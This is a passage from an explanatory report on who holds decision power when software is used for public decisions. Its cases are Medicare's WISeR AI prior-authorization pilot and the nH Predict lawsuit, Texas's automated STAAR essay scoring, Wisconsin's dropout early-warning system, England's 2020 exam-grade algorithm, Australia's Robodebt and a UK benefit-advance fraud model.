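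The effect was weaker in the second quarter than in the first, though, and some patients may only have postponed treatment. The researchers also could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. The pilot did what CMS wanted if patients did not need those procedures, but otherwise it kept people from care that Medicare covers.

### The first months

The contractors had trouble from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot and published two large batches in September and October. The second batch includes letters that CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March, which Hanson describes:

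- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February. Some were 23 days old.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS wrote in late February.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, should have opened its online portal on 5 January. CMS gave it until 5 February, and it missed that deadline too. CMS demanded a plan to fix the problem and threatened to withhold payments.
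- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent out blank or incomplete decision letters, according to doctors' complaints. CMS also saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that by 28 February it was meeting the deadlines. The October batch contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. But EFF found in the earlier records that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS had decided not to delay the start, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

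Two contractors refused over 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests they received. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If those figures are right, more than half of the requests refused at first were later approved (22 out of every 38). The first refusals may have been mistakes, or the doctors may have left out documents and then supplied them. In either case, the contractor would earn nothing from these refusals, but the patients still had to wait.

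An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association gives the most detailed account of the waits. Before WISeR, patients typically had their procedure within about two weeks. By April, approval alone took between four and eight weeks, and hospitals said they had added staff to handle the paperwork. Patients often had to reschedule several times, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. Hospitals lose income when a contractor blocks a procedure, so they are not neutral sources. The 16 hospitals also belong to only three systems, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, so the survey may mostly reflect how three organisations coped.

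Medical staff in Ohio complained of worse problems. One wrote that three patients had cried at the bedside while waiting to hear about a spinal procedure, and another reported waiting more than six weeks for a request's tracking number. These complaints are good evidence that some patients were in pain longer than necessary, but they can't show how many, because people with grievances were more likely to fill in the feedback form. As Hanson points out, CMS's letters don't track individual patients, so they don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

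It is even harder to tell what part AI played. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, and concluded after reading the first 1,000 pages that little was known about the systems. Late letters and a missing portal are administrative failures that could happen at a company without any AI. If Innovaccer approved everything at first, as it said it would, a model that refused too much can't have caused the early waits in Ohio. At Virtix, the many refusals could have come from the software, clinicians who accepted its advice too readily, strict coverage rules or poor requests. To separate these causes, an auditor would need to see what the software recommended in each case and how often the clinician disagreed.

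### The transfer of authority

CMS says WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, but it does change who applies the rules, which led to a legal dispute. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to overturn it. Purely procedural rules are exempt unless they substantially affect people outside the agency. CMS had not submitted the notice that launched WISeR, and four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have.

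In May 2026, GAO answered yes in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims from the regional claims processors to the WISeR contractors. The processors still formally pay or deny each claim, but they have to follow the contractor's decision. GAO relied partly on a 1982 case in which a court held that a change of decision-maker affected home health agencies' rights. It also reasoned that because the new decision-makers would use AI and earn money by reducing payments, they might decide some claims differently under the same coverage rules.

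The government replied that taking part in such models was voluntary. GAO found that it was voluntary for the companies but largely not for the doctors. A doctor in one of the six states must choose between a review before the treatment and a review afterwards, whereas before WISeR few claims were reviewed either way.

The finding is narrow because GAO had to consider what the notice could do, and it said the pilot's actual effect on decisions was still unclear. The authority moved from the claims processors, which are private health insurers themselves, to other private companies with different tools and a different way of earning money. Medicare has paid some other contractors a share of what they save, but they recover overpayments after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid the bill.

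Congress has not reversed CMS's decision. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up Democratic senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal WISeR, Hanson reports. A month earlier a Republican-led House committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled, and a stopgap spending law left WISeR running. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, about three weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers, so opponents could use the next spending bill to end the pilot. They have reason to hurry if they fear its expansion, because a CMS planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among services the agency might add later. Delays in those services could be much more dangerous.

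### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Original Medicare, have faced similar disputes. They receive a largely fixed payment for each member, so they too gain when they refuse care. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes class actions, congressional investigations, and hospitals and doctors leaving insurers' networks after reports that insurers used AI to help issue blanket denials.

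One of the best-known lawsuits concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The program compares a patient with earlier patients' records to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that it cut off payment based on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Few patients appealed, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to, so even if that figure is right, it isn't the program's error rate. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

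In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether the company did what it promised without ruling on Medicare's coverage rules. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence.

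That evidence needs to cover who signed the denials and how managers treated the estimates. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set targets for staff to keep patients' stays close to the length the program predicted. If a physician signs each denial but loses favour for departing from the prediction, the program has in effect made many of the decisions.

### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

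California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI in reviewing requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also prohibits AI tools from basing their conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

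Washington's SB 5395 prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have similar laws, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. A ban like this is easier to satisfy than California's rule, because an insurer could argue that a clinician's quick look is a second basis. California's rule specifies what the clinician must consider, but outsiders would still find it hard to check whether the clinician did so.

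Artificer Health contrasts the protection Washington gives privately insured patients with the position of WISeR patients there. CMS also requires a clinician to review every refusal, which weakens the contrast. But CMS wrote that requirement for its own pilot and could presumably relax it, whereas an insurer in Washington would need the legislature to change the law. State laws also generally can't regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the patients in the nH Predict case even if they had lived in California.

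### Who decided what

| | Case decisions | Design decisions | Adoption decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | The contractors: their clinicians must review refusals, but software may approve requests alone | CMS chose the services, deadlines and pay; the contractors supply the software | CMS, without submitting the notice to Congress |
| nH Predict | In dispute: the plaintiffs say the program in effect decided, and UnitedHealth denies it | naviHealth designed the program; UnitedHealth's managers determined how staff used it | UnitedHealth |
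| Reviews under SB 1120 | The insurer's licensed clinicians, if the ground is medical necessity | Insurers and their suppliers, within limits set by the legislature | Each insurer |

WISeR and SB 1120 require a clinician for refusals, but these clinicians work for the contractor or the insurer. The patient's own doctor, who has usually examined the patient, can recommend a treatment, argue for it and appeal, but can't make the payer cover it.

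Practising doctors had even less control over adoption. CMS describes WISeR as the first of its innovation models in which technology companies are the only participants. GAO records that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned CMS in July 2025 that paying companies based on how much care they deny created "a clear risk" of refusing necessary treatment. CMS launched the pilot with pay still tied to refusals. CMS had good reason not to leave the decision to doctors, since many earn money from the procedures under review, but it gave the decisions on individual cases to companies that earn money by refusing those procedures.

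## Who decides when software grades pupils or predicts who will drop out?

Texas automated most of the marking on its state school tests to save money and time. The tests, called STAAR, affect whether a pupil must take remedial classes, and the state uses them to rate every school and district from A to F. From 2023, state law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points, so pupils had to write many more answers in their own words. The law also gave the state 21 days to report results. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. It hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, The Texas Tribune reported.

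Texas's education commissioner told legislators that automated scoring would be necessary unless they provided more money, and they apparently didn't. State law doesn't specify whether people or machines should do the marking, as the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals noted in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The education agency therefore made the decision to adopt automated scoring, but the legislature had left it few alternatives.

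### How the Texas scoring engine works

The engine imitates human scorers. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that pupils first answer new questions in a field test that doesn't count towards their results. Texas educators then choose sample answers to illustrate each score. Scorers must mark such samples correctly before they mark the other answers. To develop the engine, the agency gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored twice.

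The software measures features of the writing, such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, and estimates what score a person would give. Two people normally read each essay, and each gives up to three points for ideas and two for language conventions. The software uses a separate model to predict each reader's score and combines the predictions into a score out of ten. After the live test, people score a sample of that year's answers, developers refit the software to those scores, and it scores every answer again.

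A person also scores at least a quarter of the answers, without seeing the engine's score, and the person's score is final. These answers are of three kinds:

- about 10% of all answers, picked at random to check the engine
- unusual answers, such as those full of words that never appeared in the training sample
- answers on which the engine is least likely to match a human score, often because they fall on the border between two scores.

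In spring 2024, people scored about 28% of the 9.7 million answers on the reading tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The scoring engine gives a zero, without anyone reading the answer, to any essay that has eight words or fewer or copies at least 80% of its text from the reading passage or the instructions. Together with blank answers, refusals and answers in Spanish, these made up about 10% of all essays and almost 16% of those by third graders, who are eight or nine years old. The agency based these limits partly on data about the engine and partly on a judgement about what deserves a point. Third-grade teachers probably know more than programmers about what an eight-word answer from a child that age can show.

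In the random sample, the engine's score matched the final human score on 87.1% of short answers, while two people agreed on 84.8%. This comparison slightly favors the engine, because an expert had already settled many of the human disagreements and developers had used some of the same answers to fit the engine. Essays are harder for both people and the engine to score. With four possible scores for ideas, two people gave an essay the same one only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the grade. On the combined six-point scale for ideas, the engine was at least two points away from the human score on 7% to 13% of essays.

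All these figures measure agreement with human scorers, a proxy for judging the writing correctly. If tired scorers reward neat, predictable essays, an engine that learns to do the same will agree with them closely. Teachers can reduce this problem by choosing the sample answers, because scorers use those samples to judge what good writing is, and the engine learns from the scorers.

### What the appeals show

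If a school or parent thinks a score is too low, the district can ask for a person to mark the answer again. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that the agency received 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 it raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about 21% of the requests. The engine had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people the other 42%.

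These appeals don't show that the engine gets one answer in five wrong, because districts choose which answers to send. They pay $50 for each appeal that leaves the score unchanged, so they have good reason to pick answers whose scores look too low. The success rate was at least 28% in 2025 and fell as requests tripled, as we'd expect if districts had sent their most promising cases first.

A second marking can raise a score but can't lower it, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Suppose two people disagree on 15% of short answers and the second gives the higher score in half of those cases. Marking a random sample again would raise 7.5% of scores even if no software had been involved.

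The agency prefers to cite the share of all written answers on the reading tests whose scores changed, which was less than 0.5% according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). That isn't an error rate either, because nobody had requested a rescore of most of the other answers.

People score about a quarter of the answers, and each human score was about twice as likely to be raised as a computer score. This doesn't show that people score less accurately, because they also get the unusual and borderline answers, on which anyone would make more mistakes. To compare the two fairly, the state could have experts rescore a random sample of answers without knowing whether a person or the computer scored them first, and count both the scores they raise and the scores they lower.

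Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% came back higher, many by four points or more out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded, compared with 28% for all grades. Districts' choice of which tests to appeal probably doesn't explain all of this, because they would have to be remarkably good at spotting third-grade errors. The automatic zeros, which affected third graders most in 2024, are one possible cause, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

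A few points can matter a lot to a pupil. Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests marked again, and 22 scores went up. Seven pupils who had failed the English test passed. Some of them could then skip remedial English, and one could keep an athletics period with the basketball team. The principal doubted that many parents there, most of them on low incomes, would have risked $50 on an appeal, as the district did for them.

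The state has since made some rescoring automatic. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that, starting with the December 2025 tests, it has essays marked again whenever a pupil is within one point of the next performance level. A new law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Under the rule, people recheck the scores where a small error does most harm, and pupils benefit even if their parents don't know about it. A pupil two points short still depends on an appeal. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would have gone further by telling parents about machine grading and letting them request a free human rescore for any child who failed.

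Mistakes also happen without the engine. In a separate annual review, content experts re-marked some typed answers and raised enough scores to improve the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency told The Texas Tribune that the engine had not scored any of those answers.

### Which experts a Texas court believed

Five school districts, later joined by 28 others, sued to stop the 2024 school ratings, partly because they thought the scoring was unreliable. Their administrators pointed to sudden drops in results and the many scores raised on appeal. The number of essays scoring zero had also jumped. State officials blamed a new marking scheme that gives off-topic answers zero even if their grammar is perfect, NBC DFW reported.

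In July 2025 the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case. The judges accepted that the administrators were experts in education but treated them as lay witnesses on scoring, because none was a psychometrician (a specialist in measuring ability with tests). The state had called several specialists and the districts none. One of the state's specialists, Andrew Ho of Harvard, said the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. The court also observed that when a person and the engine disagree, we can't tell from the new score which of them was right.

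That last point is correct and also applies to the agency's agreement figures. The districts also had less data than the state. A dissenting judge would have let them gather more before the court ruled, but the majority objected that the request could involve millions of scores. An expert working for the districts would have needed much of that data to say anything useful.

Under Texas law, an independent committee of specialists in assessment and psychometrics judges whether the tests are valid and reliable. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (2025), which replaces STAAR from 2027–28, requires the agency to invite about 40 teachers to review each new question it develops. Three-quarters of those taking part must approve the question, but their vote doesn't cover how software marks the answers.

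### Language models as markers

Developers fit Texas's scoring engine to each question and compare its scores with human ones. A teacher who pastes 30 essays into a chatbot usually has no such comparison. This difference matters more than the one Texas officials stress when they say their engine isn't ChatGPT, which is that it doesn't learn from one answer to the next. Many US teachers already use AI for grading, and in some of their classrooms probably nobody has checked the AI's marks.

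The evidence on language models gives reason to check how they mark. *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes research finding that AI tools typically give higher marks than people do and aren't a reliable guide to a student's performance. But when researchers at the testing organisation ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 school essays in 2024, its scores were almost a point lower than human scores on a six-point scale. The gap was somewhat larger for Asian American pupils. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4o, so a school can't use these results to predict how a current model will mark.

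A consistent bias is fairly easy to fix. If a model adds five marks to every essay, a school can subtract five. If it adds ten to half the essays and nothing to the rest, subtracting the average leaves every mark five too high or too low, and some students still rank above better ones. A school can find out which problem it has by marking a few dozen essays by hand before looking at the model's marks.

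Teachers who use chatbots in this way make all three kinds of decision themselves. They choose to use the tool, write the instructions it follows and accept or change each mark. They have more control over the chatbot than any teacher has over the Texas engine, but they probably know less about how often the software is wrong.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2011, officials at Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling school districts. The request failed, and the governor instead cut state school funding by nearly $800 million. The department then looked for a cheaper, technical way to raise graduation rates, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. In 2012 it introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS.

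DEWS estimates the probability that a pupil in the middle grades will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, discipline records, race, family income and the size of the school. Schools see each pupil's name with a colour: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. A pupil is red if the estimated chance of graduating, allowing for a margin of error, is below 78.5%. The department recommends that schools look at the red group first but doesn't require it, so counsellors and principals still decide what to do in each case.

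In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied almost a decade of data on more than 200,000 pupils. About 97% of pupils rated low-risk by the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. The Markup reported that when DEWS predicts a pupil won't graduate on time, it is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

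These findings are largely consistent. Pupils in the red group were about ten times as likely to miss graduation as those in the green group (30% against 3%), so the system sorts pupils well. But most red pupils still graduated, so anyone who reads red as "will drop out" will usually be wrong. By the earlier threshold rule, a cut-off at a 21.5% risk makes sense if overlooking a pupil who needs help is about 3.7 times as bad as helping one who doesn't. For an offer of tutoring, that seems reasonable, perhaps even too cautious.

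In Racine, middle schools once used the warnings to choose pupils for a programme that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom. A false alarm does much more harm there than in a tutoring programme, so using the same threshold for both is hard to justify. Staff had little guidance on such questions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. The department's guide for schools also did not mention that the predictions used race, gender and eligibility for free or cheaper lunches.

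### Did the warnings help?

Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity to test whether a warning helped pupils graduate. It compares pupils just below the cut-off with pupils just above it. A pupil with an estimated 78.4% chance of graduating is much like one with a 78.6% chance, but only the first gets the red label. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause. Comparing all red pupils with all green ones wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because the red pupils were already at greater risk of dropping out.

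The estimated effect of the high-risk label was a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of graduating on time, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The data are compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Restricting the analysis to schools that actively used the system didn't resolve this uncertainty. The method also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off, including those at greatest risk.

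The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had had no effect on graduation rates for pupils labelled high-risk. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the study can't rule out a rise of 5 percentage points, which would be a large success for a colour-coded list of names. But after ten years the department couldn't show that the system worked. Earlier trials of similar systems were also discouraging. One randomly assigned early warning systems to about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, and after a year it found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

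The two accounts also differ on race. The Markup found that the warnings were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones, and that state officials had known since 2021 that the predictions weren't fair. Perdomo and colleagues found the predictions more accurate for pupils who weren't white. Both can be true, because there are several ways to measure accuracy. In 2019–20, 94% of white pupils graduated on time and 75% of Black pupils did. When rates differ like this, equally reliable warnings produce more false alarms in the group with the higher risk, as in the COMPAS dispute.

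Pupils told The Markup that a high-risk label was stigmatising, whereas Perdomo and colleagues worried that a school following the scores could put white pupils ahead of others who were equally at risk and needed the help as much. That could happen if, for example, the system exaggerated white pupils' risk more than other pupils'. A department spokesperson answered the charge of racism by saying that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems" and that the state needed such tools to reduce inequality. The spokesperson also accused the journalists of misunderstanding how DEWS worked but didn't say what they had got wrong.

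### Helping schools instead of scoring pupils

Perdomo and colleagues asked what would happen if Wisconsin ignored individual scores and directed help to pupils according to their school and district, using facts such as school size, budget and local poverty. They concluded that this would raise graduation rates by at least as much as using the scores.

Part of the reason is that Wisconsin's schools are so unequal. Five schools produce 10% of the state's dropouts. Among pupils in the same school, test scores, race and other individual facts are only weakly related to who graduates. Adding those facts makes predictions slightly more accurate, but a programme that offers extra help only needs to avoid giving places to pupils who would almost certainly graduate anyway. Choosing the right schools is enough to do that, without a precise ranking of pupils.

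The argument assumes that help works about equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. If a programme only helps pupils who are about to leave, finding them matters more. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Where the result holds, better individual predictions add little, and the main question is how much money to send to the worst-off schools. Wisconsin's education officials proposed roughly this kind of funding in 2011, but elected politicians refused.

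### England's exam grades in 2020

Using a school's record to decide where to send tutors is fairly harmless, but in 2020 England used schools' records to decide individual pupils' grades. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams 18-year-olds take that largely determine their university places. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange replacement grades and to keep the national results similar to those of earlier years. Ofqual's chair later told MPs that the regulator had first advised holding the exams with social distancing.

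Teachers sent in two things for each subject: the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For larger classes, Ofqual's model used only the ranking. It worked as follows:

1. It took the share of the school's pupils who had got each grade in that subject over the previous three years, where results were available.
2. It adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
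3. It handed out the grades in order of rank, so that the top pupils got the highest grades available until those ran out.
4. It turned the ranks into approximate marks and set national grade boundaries to keep overall results close to those of previous years.

The adjustment in the second step was

share of a grade = C + r × (q − p)

C is the school's past share of that grade, q is the share we would expect from national patterns given this year's pupils' GCSE results, and p is the same estimate for the school's earlier pupils. The factor r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find.

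Suppose 20% of a school's past history pupils got an A, p is 22% and q is 25%. If r is 1, the new share is 20% + (25% − 22%), or 23%. In a class of 30, about seven pupils get an A, and the ranking decides which seven. If nobody at the school had got the top grade, A*, in three years and the GCSE results were unchanged, no pupil could get one from the model, however good they were. Similarly, if someone at the school usually failed, someone was likely to fail again.

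This calculation doesn't work for very small classes. In a class of five, one pupil is 20% of the results, so one unusually strong or weak pupil in an earlier year would distort everyone's grades. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades where a school's classes in a subject averaged five pupils or fewer. Where the average was between five and 15, it combined teachers' grades with the model's, giving the model more weight as classes got larger. This was statistically sensible but unfairly favoured private schools, because they had more small classes and teachers' grades were generally higher. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

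Ofqual had tested several models on the 2019 results. Since teachers hadn't ranked pupils that year, it ranked them by their actual exam marks, so the test couldn't reveal the harm from a bad ranking. Even with this advantage, the chosen model got a large share of individual grades wrong. Ordinary exam grades are imprecise too, though they are at least based on the pupil's own answers. Ofqual's research in 2018 had found that a candidate's chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in maths to 52% in combined English language and literature.

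Pupils received their results on 13 August 2020, and about 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Many pupils lost university places. Crowds of teenagers protested outside the education ministry, and lawyers prepared to challenge the grades in court. Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave in and let each pupil have the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

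The model's designers were specialists in assessment who knew that teachers' predictions tend to be generous. When the Royal Statistical Society offered two independent statisticians to help, Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society considered too restrictive, and they didn't take part. More outside technical scrutiny might have helped, but it couldn't have removed the basic conflict between the minister's request for stable national results and each pupil's wish for a grade based on their own work.

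Teachers knew the pupils far better, but their grades were too generous overall. About 25% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019. The model would have raised this to about 28%, and after the reversal it was about 38%. Even honest teachers could contribute to this rise. A teacher with three pupils on the edge of an A may know that one of them usually does worse in the exam, but not which one, so all three get an A. Teachers also had no common standard across schools, and higher grades made their own schools look better. In 2021, when the government cancelled exams again, teachers set the grades without a national model, and the share of A and A* grades rose above 44%.

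## Who decides when a model allocates or polices public benefits?

Benefit agencies use software to choose whom to help and to look for people they may have overpaid. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the best-known failure in policing benefits, used no AI, and its central calculation was a division simple enough to do by hand.

### Income averaging

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly, but the tax data typically gave one total for the year. The department divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

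Suppose a woman on benefit earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports this correctly. For simplicity, suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, until it reaches zero. She is entitled to nothing in the fortnights she works and A$600 in each of the others, so she receives A$7,800 over the year. Averaging her income treats her as having earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. That would entitle her to A$100 each time, or A$2,600 over the year, so the calculation shows a debt of A$5,200 even though she owes nothing.

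The error arises because a benefit can't fall below zero. Earning A$2,000 in one fortnight reduces her benefit by A$600, the whole payment. The same earnings spread over two fortnights would reduce it by A$500 each time, or A$1,000 in total. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never change, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later royal commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year doesn't match the academic year.

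Robodebt used no machine learning, and better programmers couldn't have fixed its method, because nobody can recover 26 fortnightly figures from one annual total. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that the department automated the notices of overpayment, removed human decision-makers and left recipients to deal with an online system. It also reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to show that they did not owe the money. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone might therefore need payslips from an employer they had left years earlier.

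*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), an earlier chapter by Carney, describes another way to check tax data against benefit claims. In a Swedish student welfare programme, case officers explained discrepancies in income and gave people an immediate chance to correct them.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's count, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

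### Who objected to Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, was advised by its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Early in 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison then took a proposal to Cabinet that left this warning out. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, and it rejected as "untrue" his evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice, the Goulburn Post reported. Morrison has rejected the commission's criticisms.

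People who handled cases objected too. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, warned the head of the Department of Human Services in 2017 that the scheme was producing wrong debts. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, including Carney, ruled repeatedly that averaged income did not prove a debt. But each ruling cancelled only the debt under appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. By accepting its losses instead of appealing, the department avoided a public precedent and went on averaging everyone else's income. In a 2023 chapter, Carney accuses the government of having "gamed" the appeal system and estimates that the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

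The bodies meant to catch systemic mistakes did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal. The commission's report criticised both the Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case it could not defend.

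The failure therefore had little to do with missing technical skill. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme and Cabinet adopted it. For many people, the software in effect decided their case unless they could produce evidence to stop it. Lawyers and caseworkers passed on knowledge that would have prevented the harm, but nobody who could stop the scheme had to follow their advice. Ministers wanted the savings, and Carney cites research that blames an "overly responsive" public service, meaning officials too eager to give ministers what they wanted.

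Robodebt supports the claim that domain experts should have more power over design, since they were right about income averaging from the start. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public should decide through its elected representatives, because elected ministers approved the scheme. But Cabinet wasn't told about the legal problem, so the case doesn't show what well-informed politicians would have done.

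The commission's July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's statement for the government, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. One of its 57 recommendations was to create a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Carney thinks that later reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct a wrong decision, but do much less to stop a badly designed scheme from starting.

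Robodebt victims are still waiting for some of their compensation. A Federal Court judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million. The government expected to pay before the end of 2026 and promised to exempt the money from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a bill on the exemptions in September.

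### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age adults, can ask for an advance if they can't pay their bills before the first regular payment. The advance can be up to the estimated amount of that payment, and they have to repay it later.

After the Department for Work and Pensions began taking requests for advances online, it suspected fraud in 97,780 cases by the end of 2019. Its data protection assessment, *Advances Model DWP DPIA Part 2*, quotes auditors' explanation that officials multiplied these cases by an assumed average of £1,000 or £1,500 to estimate a loss of £98 million to £147 million. The fraud was suspected and the average was assumed, but even a fraction of that estimate would have been a serious loss. For a time, the department made all claimants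 attend an appointment before it paid an advance.

Since May 2022 a model has helped to choose whom to check. It works as follows:

1. When someone requests an advance, the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model.
2. The model, which its developers trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that this one is fraudulent.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the request goes to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines it.
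4. If neither the model nor any other fraud check picks out the request, the department usually pays on the same day.

The employee doesn't see the score and isn't told that the model picked the case. The same queue also includes some low-risk requests chosen at random. These are sensible precautions against automation bias, because the employee has no model assessment to agree with, but they don't protect anyone from the employee's own prejudices.

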